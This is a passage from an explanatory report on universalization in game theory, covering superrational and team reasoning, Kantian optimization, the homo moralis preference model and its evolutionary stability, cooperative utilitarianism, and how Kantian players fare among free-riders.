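With payoffs of 8, 0, 10 and 6, the same calculation gives 6 − 2ω + 4ω². This exceeds the 6 from mutual defection only if ω is above 1/2, so a team reasoner defects when the partner is more likely than not to think as an individual. A simple Kantian player compares 8 with 6 and cooperates at any value of ω. Hofstadter's argument applies only to players who know that they all reason alike, so it does not cover this case.

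Sugden's version of team reasoning protects members from exploitation. Players who endorse it commit to acting as a team, but they act on that commitment only if they have reason to believe that the others have made it too. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that comes into force once enough countries have ratified it. The assurance could come from public promises or a long record of cooperation, which are also plausible sources of the trust that Roemer's Kantian players need.

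Similarity between players can lead them to doubt each other as well as trust each other. Hofstadter describes a game invented by Robert Wolf, a mathematician, in which twenty former classmates sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. Those who refrain get $1,000 each if nobody pushes, and nothing if anyone does. Refraining is the best common action, and everyone refraining is also a Nash equilibrium. But a player maximizing expected payoff should refrain only if the chance that all nineteen others refrain is at least 10%. If the others decide independently, each must refrain with a probability of about 89% or more.

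A player who feels a slight doubt, and believes the others think the same way, must conclude they feel it too. The risk is then larger than it seemed, which gives everyone more reason to push the button. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and observes that quick thinkers may be more vulnerable to it than slow ones. Wolf said he would push the button even if the other players were all logicians.

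### When players should not all do the same thing

So far the best plan has been for everyone to take the same action, but in some Prisoner's Dilemmas the total payoff is largest when one player cooperates and the other defects. For example, mutual cooperation might pay 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 8 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is still dominant and mutual cooperation still beats mutual defection, but the lopsided outcomes total 8, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. Gold and Sugden note that the usual definition of the Prisoner's Dilemma excludes such games by requiring mutual cooperation to pay each player more than the average of the two lopsided payoffs.

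If both players cooperate with the same probability p, each expects

3p² + 8p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 6p − 4p².

The derivative, 6 − 8p, is zero at p = 3/4, where each player expects 3.25. This is slightly more than the 3 from certain cooperation, because exactly one of them defects with probability 3/8. A Kantian player who can randomize therefore cooperates only three-quarters of the time. In Hofstadter's original game, the corresponding formula is 1 + 3p − p², which rises until p = 1, so randomizing does not help there.

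| What the players do | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| **Both defect (Nash)** | 1 | 1 |
| **Both cooperate** | 3 | 3 |
| **Both cooperate with probability 3/4** | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| **Player 1 cooperates, player 2 defects** | 0 | 8 |
| **One coin toss decides who defects** | 4 | 4 |

Roemer proves that no other pair of independent randomizations is better for both players than the Kantian one. A team can do better by assigning roles, which raises the average to 4. But there are two equally good ways to assign them, and Gold and Sugden's argument works only if a single combination is best, so the players need something to break the tie, such as a coin toss that both can see. With the coin, Kantian players could also reach 4 if the "same action" could be a rule that treats them differently, such as "player 1 defects on heads and player 2 on tails".

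Hofstadter invented a more extreme case, the Platonia Dilemma. Twenty people who cannot contact one another are each told that they will win a billion dollars if they are the only one to reply. If all reply or none do, nobody wins. The best common strategy is to reply with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38% chance that someone wins, or just under 2% for each player. A team that could name one member in advance to reply would win for certain.

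Randomizing also takes self-control, because a player whose roll rules out replying has no chance of winning and may be tempted to reply anyway. Hofstadter answers that someone who ignores the roll never really decided to follow it.

Hofstadter then tried something similar on the magazine's readers. The prize in this "Luring Lottery" was a million dollars divided by the total number of entries, and readers could claim any number of entries on a single postcard. Hofstadter guessed that 10,000 people had read the column closely. If each had entered once with a probability of 1 in 6,667, the expected prize would have been nearly $520,000. Instead, more than 2,000 people wrote in. Of these, 1,133 asked for a single entry, and those entries alone would have cut the prize to less than $900. Dozens of others competed to name the largest number they could, reducing the prize to almost nothing. The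 lottery is weak evidence about how people behave when the stakes are real, because a reader who expected a few huge entries had nothing to lose by joining in.

Istrate identifies two further problems with common strategies. Finding the best common randomization is NP-hard even in symmetric two-player games, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Several common actions may also be equally good, and players who choose different ones can do very badly. Suppose four players are paid only if they all pick the same one of three equally good options. Asking "What if everyone did that?" gives the same answer for all three, so it doesn't help them choose, and if each picks at random, they all match only once in 27 attempts on average.

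*Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018) proves that symmetric games have superrational solutions, but the proof requires players to have the same actions to choose from. Team reasoning applies directly to players in unequal positions once the group has an objective, though the choice of objective can be contentious. For example, maximizing the group's total in the unequal contribution game would leave player 1 with a loss.

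### The charge of magical thinking

In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) dismisses as fallacies attempts to show that cooperation is rational in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In his view, the game lacks the conditions that make cooperation rational, so mutual defection is no more paradoxical than a strong swimmer drowning with his feet encased in concrete.

The objection rests on dominance. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so cooperating could be the better choice only if the other player's action depended on the first player's. But the players choose separately, so neither can influence the other. Istrate reports that the social theorist Jon Elster sees a form of magical thinking in Kantian optimization, because people act as if they could control things they cannot.

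Hofstadter denies relying on any such influence. If the other players' answers to the division problem are already in sealed envelopes, a player who corrects their own answer from 49 to 39 will also change their mind about what the envelopes contain, though the contents stay the same. Similarly, a player who finds a compelling argument for cooperating learns that other rational players have found it too.

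This reply answers the charge of magic, but it does not show that cooperation is rational. Binmore can agree that two rational players will choose alike, since the dominance argument implies that both will defect. Similarity rules out the outcomes in which only one player cooperates, but it leaves both mutual cooperation and mutual defection possible. Hofstadter decides between these by letting each player compare them as if either could still happen, whereas someone who accepts the dominance argument thinks mutual defection is already settled. *Superrational types* acknowledges that superrationality adds to ordinary payoff maximization the assumption that all players identify with one another and therefore act alike.

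Evidential reasoning offers a more modest defence. A player's own choice may be evidence of what similar people will choose, even if it has no effect on them. Suppose the other player will match my choice with probability r, whichever choice I make. If I cooperate, I expect 3r, and if I defect, I expect 5 − 4r. Cooperating is better when r is above 5/7, or about 71%, so the players do not have to be perfectly alike. The evidence is strongest between exact copies, which AI agents can be. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2013), in *Evidential equilibria*, argue that people who are unsure what others will do often treat their own actions as evidence. They classify this under heuristics and biases, so their work helps explain why people cooperate but does not show that cooperating is rational.

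The weak point is the assumption that a player's final choice gives that player new evidence. Scott Buresh, one of Hofstadter's twenty friends, felt drawn to cooperate about a third of the time. Assuming that this was typical, Buresh predicted six or seven cooperators and defected, because defecting paid more against that number. Hofstadter objects that the others could make the same calculation, so Buresh should not have treated their choices as fixed. But six people did cooperate, as predicted, and Buresh collected $43. Buresh's inclination was good evidence about the group, but once Buresh had taken it into account, the decision to defect may not have revealed anything more.

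The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem. A player can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box that holds a sum of money. A reliable predictor has already put a larger sum in the closed box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. Fourny (2017) associates taking both boxes with Nash reasoning, because the player's choice cannot change what is already in them. People who take only the closed box treat the choice and the prediction as linked. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) builds on this second approach to extend superrationality to games between unequal players.

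Team reasoning avoids the question of evidence. Gold and Sugden accept that defecting is the only rational choice for someone who acts as an individual. They argue that the payoffs in the table describe what each player wants as an individual, and that a member of a team may rationally pursue something else. Against this kind of claim, Binmore argues that if the players want something else, the table describes the wrong game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the dispute is partly about what to call a payoff. Hi-Lo is a better test because the individual and the team want the same outcome, but only the team reasoner has an argument for choosing high.

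Roemer's Kantian players do not need to believe that their choices influence or reveal anyone else's. They ask which joint action they would prefer, which does not require predicting what others will do. They act on the answer because they think it is the right thing to do and trust others to do the same. This trust comes from past experience or social convention, and some people need more of it than others. Roemer calls people "conditional Kantians" if, for example, they recycle only when a large enough share of their community does.

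A norm is not an inference, so the charge of fallacy does not apply to it. But even a player who trusts the other to cooperate gets a higher payoff by defecting, so self-interest gives no reason to follow the norm. Roemer attributes cooperation to morality but does not include that morality in the players' preferences. On Binmore's approach, a player who knowingly turns down a payoff of 5 for one of 3 must care about something the payoffs leave out, and the theorist should add it.

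## Universalization as a preference: the homo moralis model

Alger and Weibull put morality into the preferences, as Binmore would require. Their agent, homo moralis, takes other people's actions as given but weighs what it actually earns against what it would earn if others acted as it does. Let π(x, y) be the material payoff, such as money or offspring, to someone who plays x against a partner who plays y. The utility of homo moralis is

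u(x, y) = (1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x).

The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of morality. At κ = 0 the agent is homo oeconomicus, the self-interested player of standard economics. At κ = 1 it is homo kantiensis, who ignores what the partner does and picks the action that would be best if both took it. In a larger group, the agent imagines that each other member independently switches to the agent's action with probability κ.

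The switch is only a thought experiment. Fosgerau and Weibull (2026), in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, stress that κ is a preference and that the agent does not expect others to imitate them. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024), in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, note that this preference has a similar mathematical effect to magical thinking. But a magical thinker overestimates how often others will match them, while a homo moralis may cooperate even when correctly predicting that a partner will defect. Asking people about their expectations therefore helps distinguish the two, as van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) do in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* when they estimate κ from laboratory choices.

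### Partly moral players in the two games

In the contribution game, a player with degree of morality κ who gives x while the partner gives y has the utility

(1 + κ)x + (1 − κ)y − x²/2.

This is largest at x = 1 + κ, whatever the partner gives. When κ is 1/2, both players give 1.5 and earn 1.875, which is three-quarters of the way from the Nash payoff of 1.5 to the best common payoff of 2. The gain is more than half of what is possible because the first increases above the selfish contribution raise the payoff most. In the ten-player version, each player gives 1 + 9κ.

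In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best choice can depend on the partner. The table shows the utility of each action for a player who does not randomize.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 3κ |
| **Defect** | 5 − 4κ | 1 |

The player cooperates with a defector if κ is at least 1/3, but with a cooperator only if κ is at least 1/2. The moral reason to cooperate is equally strong in both cases, since mutual cooperation yields 2 more than mutual defection. The threshold is higher against a cooperator because defecting gains the player 2 (5 instead of 3), compared with 1 against a defector (1 instead of 0).

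A player with κ = 0.4 therefore cooperates with defectors but defects on cooperators. When two such players meet, one cooperates and the other defects in every pure-strategy equilibrium. This pattern depends on the payoffs. If defecting gained more against a defector than against a cooperator, the order of the thresholds would reverse, and a partly moral player could cooperate only with cooperators.

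The change is more gradual when players can randomize, because the more often both already cooperate, the less a further increase in cooperation adds to their payoffs. Two equally moral players then always defect if κ is at most 1/4 and always cooperate if κ is at least 2/3. Between those values, Alger and Weibull's general formula implies that each cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ), which is about 43% at κ = 0.4.

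Fosgerau and Weibull apply the model to shoppers whose purchases damage the environment. In a large population, a moral consumer buys a good only if its value to her exceeds its price by more than κ times the environmental cost. If this cost is 10 and all consumers know it and have κ = 0.3, they already take 3 of it into account, so the best tax in the model is 7. But if consumers also know that the state returns the revenue to them, the best tax is 10. At that rate, the revenue from each purchase exactly offsets the damage, so asking "What if everyone bought this?" gives them no reason to abstain, and they act like selfish consumers even though their κ is still 0.3.

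### Which degree of morality survives

People may acquire their preferences from parents, teachers or others around them. Alger and Weibull ask which preferences would last if people act on their preferences but material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Their answer depends on who meets whom. Suppose almost everyone in a population has one type of preference, and a few newcomers, called mutants, have another. Assortativity, σ, measures how much more likely people are to meet their own type than they would be under random matching. When mutants are very rare, σ is the probability that a mutant meets another mutant.

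With random matching σ is zero, but relatives often share their preferences. If each child copies one parent at random, someone with a rare preference probably got it from the only parent who had it, and a sibling copied the same parent with probability 1/2. So σ is 1/2 for siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings. Schools can have a similar effect. Suppose a new ethics course changes the values of 40 students in a class of 100, and half of all graduates later go into business with a classmate. For each of the 40, the probability of having a partner with the new values is 1/2 × 39/99, or about 0.2.

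Now suppose the established residents play x and the mutants play y. Nobody can see anyone else's type, so residents cannot treat mutants differently. Residents meet almost only each other and earn π(x, x). Mutants meet a resident with probability 1 − σ and another mutant with probability σ, so on average they earn

(1 − σ)·π(y, x) + σ·π(y, y).

This is the utility of a homo moralis who plays y against x, with σ in place of κ. If the residents are homo moralis with κ = σ, they play the action that maximizes this expression, and mutants who do anything else earn less. If the residents play an action that does not maximize it, mutants with a better action earn more and spread. Alger and Weibull call the type with κ = σ homo hamiltonensis, after William Hamilton, the biologist who showed how natural selection can favour helping relatives.

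The next table applies this to siblings who play the contribution game. With σ = 1/2, the theorem picks out a contribution of 1.5.

| Residents give | Residents earn | Mutants who give 1 earn | Mutants who give 1.5 earn | Mutants who give 2 earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.625 | 1.5 |
| **1.5** | 1.875 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.75 |
| **2** | 2 | 2 | 2.125 | 2 |

Mutants who give 1.5 do better than selfish residents, who give 1, and also better than fully Kantian residents, who give 2. Only residents who give 1.5 can resist invasion by mutants. A population of these residents earns less than a population of full Kantians, so evolution in this model does not produce the best result for the population.

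### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to a very large population whose members meet in pairs to play a symmetric game, with payoffs that vary continuously with their actions. Members cannot choose or leave their partners. Homo moralis must also have a unique best reply to its own equilibrium action. To show that other types fail, Alger and Weibull assume that each of these types has only one equilibrium action when its members play each other, and that a mutant committed to any given action can appear.

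Alger and Weibull's result also depends on preferences being private. If others can see them, unselfish preferences may benefit the people who hold them by changing how others act. For example, someone known to resent unfair offers may receive better ones. Earlier theorists had found that evolution favors selfishness when preferences are private and matching is random, and Alger and Weibull's result agrees in that case.

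The theorem cannot rule out mutants who behave exactly like the residents, since both earn the same payoff. In the contribution game, for instance, an altruist who gives the partner's payoff a weight of σ also contributes 1 + σ. Homo moralis stands out because σ depends only on how people meet, so the same κ is right for every game the theorem covers.

Selfishness is stable when σ is zero because rare mutants meet only residents and can earn no more than the payoff from a selfish best reply, which selfish residents already play. With any positive σ, a mutant's payoff also depends on how well its action does against itself. In the contribution game, even a small σ raises the best contribution above 1, so selfish residents earn less than mutants who give slightly more. Alger and Weibull prove that selfishness is unstable for any positive σ in games where the partner's action always affects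 a player's payoff and each further increase in a player's own action brings a smaller gain or a larger loss.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is an exception. Homo moralis with κ of at most 1/4 defects there, as a selfish player does, so selfish players can survive when σ is at most 1/4. Selfishness can also survive at any σ when each person's payoff does not depend on what others do, because the choice that is best for each person is then also the moral one.

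The degree of morality that survives may differ across parts of a person's life. Alger and Weibull expect people to be more moral within the family than in a large market. If people can also see which group a partner belongs to, and new values start within a single group, the theory predicts some morality towards members and none towards outsiders, so people might ask "What if everyone did that?" only when dealing with their own group. In the business school example, κ would be about 0.39 towards classmates and zero towards everyone else.

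### Moralists and altruists

An altruist maximizes their own payoff plus α times the partner's, where α is a number between 0 and 1. In the contribution game altruists give 1 + α, so their contributions alone cannot distinguish them from moralists. Alger and Weibull (2017) show in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* that the two behave differently in coordination games such as Hi-Lo.

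An altruist who expects the partner in Hi-Lo to choose low also chooses low, however large α is. A moralist with the same expectation gets a utility of 1 from choosing low and 2κ from choosing high, and so chooses high if κ is above 1/2. Such a moralist also chooses high when expecting the partner to choose high, so two of them are sure to reach the better outcome. If a moralist chooses high and the partner chooses low, however, both players get nothing.

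In a large population, this willingness to act alone can change a social norm. Suppose people earn 1 for each other person they match by choosing low and 2 for each they match by choosing high, and everyone starts at low. People with κ above 1/2 switch to high even if nobody else does. Selfish people follow once more than a third of the others have switched, so if more than a third of the population has κ above 1/2, everyone eventually moves to high. Altruists would not start the change, because switching alone only lowers payoffs.

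Ariel Rubinstein, a game theorist, suggested an example in which the moralist does worse. Two players earn something only if they choose different actions, with 2 going to the one who chooses A and 1 to the one who chooses B. A visitor arrives in a country where everyone chooses A. A selfish or altruistic visitor chooses B, so the visitor gets 1 and the host gets 2. A Homo kantiensis visitor chooses A or B with equal probability, because that is the best strategy if both players use it. This halves the expected earnings of both visitor and host.

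Morality can also make threats less credible. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here, two selfish players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect forever after any defection, if they value the next round at least half as much as the current one. Two players with κ = 0.4 cannot use this threat, because each would rather cooperate with a defector than keep punishing, and they are not moral enough to cooperate without it. The problem affects moralists with κ between 1/3 and 1/2, and altruists with α between 1/4 and 2/3, however patient they are. Alger and Weibull state that moralists avoid it in games where, as here, defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector. But the formulas in the same article give thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2 for this game, so moralists with κ between those values still have the problem.

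### How the preference differs from Kantian optimization

Homo kantiensis chooses like Roemer's simple Kantian player in a symmetric game, but an agent with a lower κ also considers what the partner will actually do. The player with κ = 0.4, for example, cooperates with a known defector and exploits a known cooperator. A simple Kantian player would cooperate with both, and Roemer's conditional Kantian would cooperate only if enough others did.

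Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe see several advantages in treating morality as a preference. People can be moral to different degrees and can also care about others, and economists can keep using Nash equilibrium. The approach is harder to apply when players are unequal, because "the payoff if others acted as I do" has a clear meaning only when everyone is in the same position. For games with two different positions, Alger and Weibull therefore assume that each person is equally likely to be in either one and chooses a rule that covers both.

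This assumption matters in the unequal contribution game. A fully moral person who might be either player chooses the rule with the highest average payoff, and so gives 5, just like a player who maximizes the sum. Whoever becomes player 1 then takes a loss. Roemer's Kantian players avoid this because they know their positions from the start. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe expect the moral concern to weaken or disappear when people know their role and do not consider that they could have had the other.

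## What happens to universalizing players among free-riders

Suppose one player in the contribution game is a Kantian and the other is a Nash player, who gives 1 whatever the partner does. A simple Kantian gives 2 and earns 1, while the Nash player earns 2.5. If both gave 1, each would earn 1.5, so the Kantian ends up 0.5 worse off and the free-rider 1 better off.

A Kantian who uses the multiplicative test loses less. If this player gives x and imagines scaling both contributions by r, the payoff is

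r(x + 1) − r²x²/2.

This payoff is largest at r = 1 when x² = x + 1, so the Kantian gives about 1.62 and earns about 1.31, while the Nash player earns about 2.12. The Kantian gives less than 2 because scaling up both contributions looks less attractive when the partner gives little. A 10% rise would bring an extra 0.1 from this partner, compared with 0.2 from one who gives 2. The Kantian won't receive even the 0.1, because the Nash player will keep giving 1.

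Sloev and Lianos prove that the same pattern holds for any public good of this form. A Kantian paired with a Nash player gives more than the Nash level but less than the best common contribution. The Kantian earns less than each would earn if both were Nash players, and the Nash partner earns more.

The next table shows what a player of each type earns, using the multiplicative test for the Kantian.

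| | Partner is Kantian | Partner is Nash |
|---|---|---|
| **Kantian** | 2 | 1.31 |
| **Nash** | 2.12 | 1.5 |

The payoffs to Kantian and Nash players themselves form a Prisoner's Dilemma. A Nash player earns more than a Kantian would against either type of partner, but two Kantians paired together earn more than two Nash players. If players meet at random and the type that earns more spreads, Kantians die out.

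Kantians can survive among Nash players if players tend to meet their own type. With assortativity σ, a rare Kantian earns 2σ + 1.31(1 − σ) on average, which exceeds the Nash players' 1.5 when σ is above about 0.28. Kantians who are already common can survive at lower values, because a rare Nash player among them earns 1.5σ + 2.12(1 − σ), which is less than the Kantians' 2 when σ is above about 0.19. Between the two thresholds, whichever type is already common survives. Half-siblings, with a σ of 1/4, fall in this range. For simple Kantians, who always give 2, both thresholds are 1/2. These figures compare only two types, whereas Alger and Weibull's theorem allows for every degree of morality and favours a player who gives 1 + σ.

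### Recognizing free-riders

Kantians could also protect themselves by playing Nash against Nash players. *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* (Curry and Roemer, 2012) assumes that Kantians do this whenever they know their partner's type, since there is no point in cooperating with someone who won't. In the contribution game, two Kantians then earn 2 each, and the players in every other pair earn 1.5 each. Kantians earn more on average as long as they sometimes meet each other, so they drive Nash players to extinction even with random matching.

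The result reverses when types are hidden. Curry and Roemer's Kantian knows only what share of the population is Kantian. She chooses the action that would be best if every Kantian took it and Nash players did not change theirs. In the contribution game, if the Kantian share is q, she gives 1 + q. She earns q²/2 less than a Nash player, because both types meet the same mix of partners and contributing 1 maximizes a player's own payoff. The disadvantage shrinks as Kantians become rarer but persists as long as there are any.

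In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, Kantians with hidden types always cooperate if they make up at least half the population. At exactly half, they earn 1.5 on average and Nash players earn 3. As their share falls below half, they cooperate less often, and at a quarter they stop cooperating altogether. They can then survive, but only by behaving exactly like Nash players.

Curry and Roemer find the same reversal in a game where one of two players, chosen at random, divides a sum of money. Nash players keep everything, while Kantians who recognize each other split it equally. The Kantians do better because each player values the first half of the money more than the second, and so prefers a certain half to an even chance of everything. When types are hidden, Kantians keep more but still do worse than Nash players. For example, if payoffs grow with the square root of the money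 and half the population are Nash players, a Kantian who divides the money keeps 80%.

Kantians therefore need a way to identify each other. Programs may be able to inspect each other's code, but people usually have to rely on signals. Curry and Roemer discuss the "secret handshake", an idea from the economist Arthur Robson in which cooperators recognize each other by a shared signal. They expect it to work only for a while, because a Nash player who learns the signal can use it and then defect. The signal may still help a community decide whom to punish. Defection alone does not show that someone is a Nash player, since Kantians also defect against Nash players. But someone who gives the Kantian signal, receives it in return and then defects cannot excuse the defection as a response to a Nash player.

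Once Kantians are common, they can resist Nash players even if recognition is imperfect. Suppose Kantians always recognize each other but mistake a Nash player for a Kantian with probability e, and give 2 when they do. A rare Nash player among them earns 1.5 + e, which is less than 2 if e is below 1/2. Rare Kantians do worse under random matching, because each mistake lowers their payoff by 0.5 and they almost never meet another Kantian to offset the loss. They can spread only if σ/(1 − σ) is greater than e. With a 10% error rate, σ must be above about 0.09, far below the 1/2 that simple Kantians need when they cannot recognize anyone.

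### Cooperating with whoever else is cooperating

Utilitarians, who want to produce the best consequences for everyone, face a similar problem. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) identifies two requirements for a utilitarian theory. Each person who follows it should do the best they can in their own circumstances, and any group who follow it should do the best they can as a group.

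*Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a summary of Regan's argument, illustrates the conflict with two people, Whiff and Poof, who can each push or not push. The result is best if both push, worth 6 if neither does, and worth nothing if only one does. When neither pushes, each is doing the best they can given what the other does, so both have followed the usual utilitarian advice and still missed the best result. If both instead did whatever would be best if everyone did it, they would push and avoid this outcome. But someone who followed that rule alone would push and end up with nothing.

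Regan proves that no theory can meet both requirements if it only specifies which acts to perform, so he adds a procedure. Each person should first identify the others who are willing and able to cooperate, then do their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it behaves. Whiff pushes if Poof is cooperating, but not if Poof has already decided not to push. Regan traces the idea to a neglected passage by the economist Roy Harrod, which the philosopher Jonathan Harrison had dismissed as circular or self-contradictory. The worry is understandable, because whether Poof counts as a cooperator may depend on what Poof concludes about Whiff, and vice versa. Regan argues that a careful version avoids the problem.

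Regan's procedure does not protect cooperators from exploitation, since it aims at the good of everyone, including free-riders. In the contribution game, a lone cooperator following it would still give 2 to a Nash partner. The cooperator's payoff is 0.5 lower than if it gave 1, but the partner's is 1 higher, so the total payoff rises.

Grafton, Kompas and Long (2017), in *A brave new world?*, apply a similar restriction to players who care about their own payoffs. In their model, countries choose how much to emit, and each has a set of "co-movers", the players it imagines changing their emissions along with it. The result is a Nash equilibrium if each country's only co-mover is itself, and a Kantian equilibrium if every country counts all the others. In the mixed case, Kantian countries count only one another, and Nash countries count only themselves.

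In the ten-player contribution game, if k of the players are Kantians who count only each other when they universalize, one more unit from each of them adds k to each Kantian's benefit. Each Kantian therefore gives k, while Nash players still give 1.

| Kantians out of ten | Each Kantian gives | Each Kantian earns | Each Nash player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| **2** | 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
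| **3** | 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| **4** | 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| **9** | 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| **10** | 10 | 50 | – |

Counting only fellow Kantians protects a small group. If three Kantians each gave 10, as though everyone would, they would earn −13 each. If they count only each other, they each earn 11.5, more than the 9.5 they would get if everyone played Nash. Grafton and colleagues find the same pattern in their climate model, where the Kantian countries act as if they had merged into a single country that plays Nash against the rest. Both Kantian and Nash countries are better off as the Kantian share grows.

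However, Nash players gain more. A player earns 11.5 whether or not they become the third Kantian, and becoming the fourth lowers their payoff from 15.5 to 14. Self-interest alone would therefore support a group of only two or three. Grafton and colleagues report that standard models of climate agreements predict coalitions of the same size. Kantian countries can sustain a larger group because they do not consider whether they would gain by leaving on their own. But if countries copied whichever type earned more, the Kantian group would shrink.

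The advantage of restricting universalization to fellow Kantians also depends on how Nash players respond. Nash players always give 1 in the contribution game, but in a common-pool resource they may take more when others hold back. *The Tragedy of the Commons and Socialization* (Bezin and Ponthière, 2016) models shepherds who share a pasture. A Nash shepherd adds sheep when others graze fewer, because each sheep then has more grass. "Pure" Kantians choose the number of sheep that would be best if everyone chose it, so they graze the same number however few Kantians there are. "Impure" Kantians choose the number that would be best if all Kantians chose it, so they behave almost like Nash shepherds when they are rare. For a given share of Kantians, impure Kantians are better protected from exploitation than pure ones, but the pasture holds more sheep in total.

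*A Dynamic Game with Interaction between Kantian Players and Nashian Players* (2019) extends the analysis to players who draw on a resource indefinitely and finds that a large enough share of Kantians can substantially ease the tragedy of the commons without punishment.

*Experiment-inspired comments on John Roemer's theory of cooperation* (Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre, 2017) points out that Roemer's conditional Kantians, who cooperate only when enough others do, need to estimate how many others will cooperate, and that in equilibrium this estimate must be correct. There may also be more than one equilibrium. If each of ten neighbours recycles only when at least five others do, there is one equilibrium in which all of them recycle and another in which none do. Their shared willingness to cooperate does not determine which of these happens.

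### Measuring from the Nash contribution

Sloev and Lianos look for a Kantian who can avoid exploitation by a Nash player without changing methods. Their solution uses the fact that zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. If a partner contributes nothing, scaling both contributions changes only the Kantian's own, so the multiplicative test becomes an ordinary search for the best reply. A Nash player in the contribution game gives 1, so Sloev and Lianos measure contributions from the Nash level instead of from zero, which makes the Nash player's extra contribution zero.

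The Kantian in a mixed pair now considers scaling only the amounts above 1. Any extra she gives would cost her more than it brings, because the partner has no extra to scale, so she gives 1 and both players earn 1.5. When two Kantians meet, an extra contribution of 1 from each passes the test. They therefore give 2 each and earn 2. The table of payoffs by type becomes:

| | Partner is Kantian | Partner is Nash |
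|---|---|---|
| **Kantian** | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Nash** | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A player now never earns less by being Kantian than by being Nash, and earns more when the opponent is also Kantian. Sloev and Lianos show that the Kantian type is evolutionarily stable: a few Nash players who enter a Kantian population earn less than the Kantians and cannot spread. A Nash population is not stable, because even a small group of Kantians earns more than the Nash players.

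The result depends heavily on the point from which the Kantian measures contributions. Sloev and Lianos call this reference-point dependence. If she measures from 0.5, for instance, she contributes 1.5 in a mixed pair and earns 1.375, while the Nash player earns 2. As the starting point rises from zero to 1, the free-rider's advantage gradually disappears.

These payoffs are the same as in Curry and Roemer's model with visible types, and Sloev and Lianos also assume visible types. Changing the starting point does not remove the need for this assumption. If Kantians know only that a share q of the population is Kantian, and choose one contribution for all partners, the test on extra contributions leads them to give 1 + q and earn q²/2 less than Nash players, just as when they measure from zero.

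The result also requires the two Kantians to choose the efficient equilibrium. Giving no extra is an equilibrium too, and if they settle there, every pair earns 1.5 and Kantians have no advantage. Sloev and Lianos assume that the Kantians choose the better equilibrium. This assumption is mild if the players can try small changes together, because once both give the same extra amount below 1, however small, both want to scale it up to 1. The assumption is stronger if each has to choose once without knowing what the other will do.

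A further assumption is that the Nash player has a dominant action. That action, 1, is an obvious reference level, and the Nash player stays there whatever the Kantian does. On a shared pasture, by contrast, a Nash shepherd would respond to a neighbour's restraint by adding sheep. The Nash shepherd's difference from the reference level would then no longer be zero, so scaling would change it. In a game with several Nash equilibria, such as Hi-Lo, the players would also have to agree on which one to measure from.

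Even in the contribution game, a self-interested partner may do better by planning ahead. Suppose the partner visibly gives 1 + z before the Kantian applies the test. The Kantian responds by giving 1 + √z, so an extra 0.04 from the partner brings an extra 0.2 from the Kantian. The Kantian then earns 1.5 + z/2, which is never below the Nash payoff. But the partner does best when z is about 0.63, earning about 2.10 while the Kantian earns about 1.81. Two Kantians paired together earn only 2 each, so partners who plan this way could spread through a Kantian population.

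It is debatable whether Sloev and Lianos's Kantian is still universalizing when she faces a Nash player. She asks whether she would like both of them to scale their extra contributions, but this is the same as asking whether she would like to change her own. She would like both of them to give 2, but the choice of reference point keeps that preference from affecting what she does. In her defence, she could happily see everyone adopt the policy of giving 2 to fellow Kantians and 1 to everyone else, because both players in every pair would then give 2. On this view, she universalizes a rule for responding to different partners, and her contribution to a Nash player is only one of its consequences. Sloev and Lianos leave open how players would come to choose the reference point.

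### Must one type disappear?

Free-riders have no advantage in Hi-Lo, where each player wants to match the other. Roemer has claimed that Kantians drive Nash players to extinction in pure coordination games like this one. Laslier's *Do Kantians drive others to extinction?* (2020) uses an explicit model of evolution to show that this does not always happen.

In Hi-Lo, whether Kantians displace Nash players depends on which equilibrium the Nash players are in. Kantians always choose high. In the mixed equilibrium, each Nash player chooses high a third of the time and earns 2/3 against anyone. A Kantian earns 2/3 against a Nash player but 2 against another Kantian, so Kantians take over. If the Nash players all choose low, a Kantian earns nothing against them, and Kantians do better only if they make up more than a third of the population. If the Nash players all choose high, the two types behave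 identically and neither displaces the other.

Nash players can also learn. Like the selfish people who followed the moralists to a new norm, they gain by switching from low to high once more than a third of the population chooses high. If they switch quickly enough, they survive, and everyone reaches the better outcome. By prompting this switch, the Kantians lose the advantage that would have let them replace the Nash players.

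Kantians may also survive without earning more than others. In Bezin and Ponthière's model, parents want their children to reason as they do and make an effort to teach them to. Both pure and impure Kantians then persist in the long run alongside Nash shepherds, whatever their initial share of the population. The parents' efforts depend on how many sheep each type grazes, so a policy that changes grazing can also change the share of Kantians in the next generation. A limit on sheep per shepherd can reduce that share and leave the pasture more crowded than it would be without the limit. In the model's numerical examples, a weak limit can have this effect, while even a low tax on sheep can reduce crowding.

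## The universalization model of human moral judgment

So far, this report has described universalization as a way for players to choose their own actions. Levine and colleagues study it as a way for people to judge the actions of others. In their experiments, participants read a short story and decide whether a character's action is acceptable. The participants have nothing to gain or lose, so their judgments may not match what people do when their own money is at stake.

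### Threshold problems

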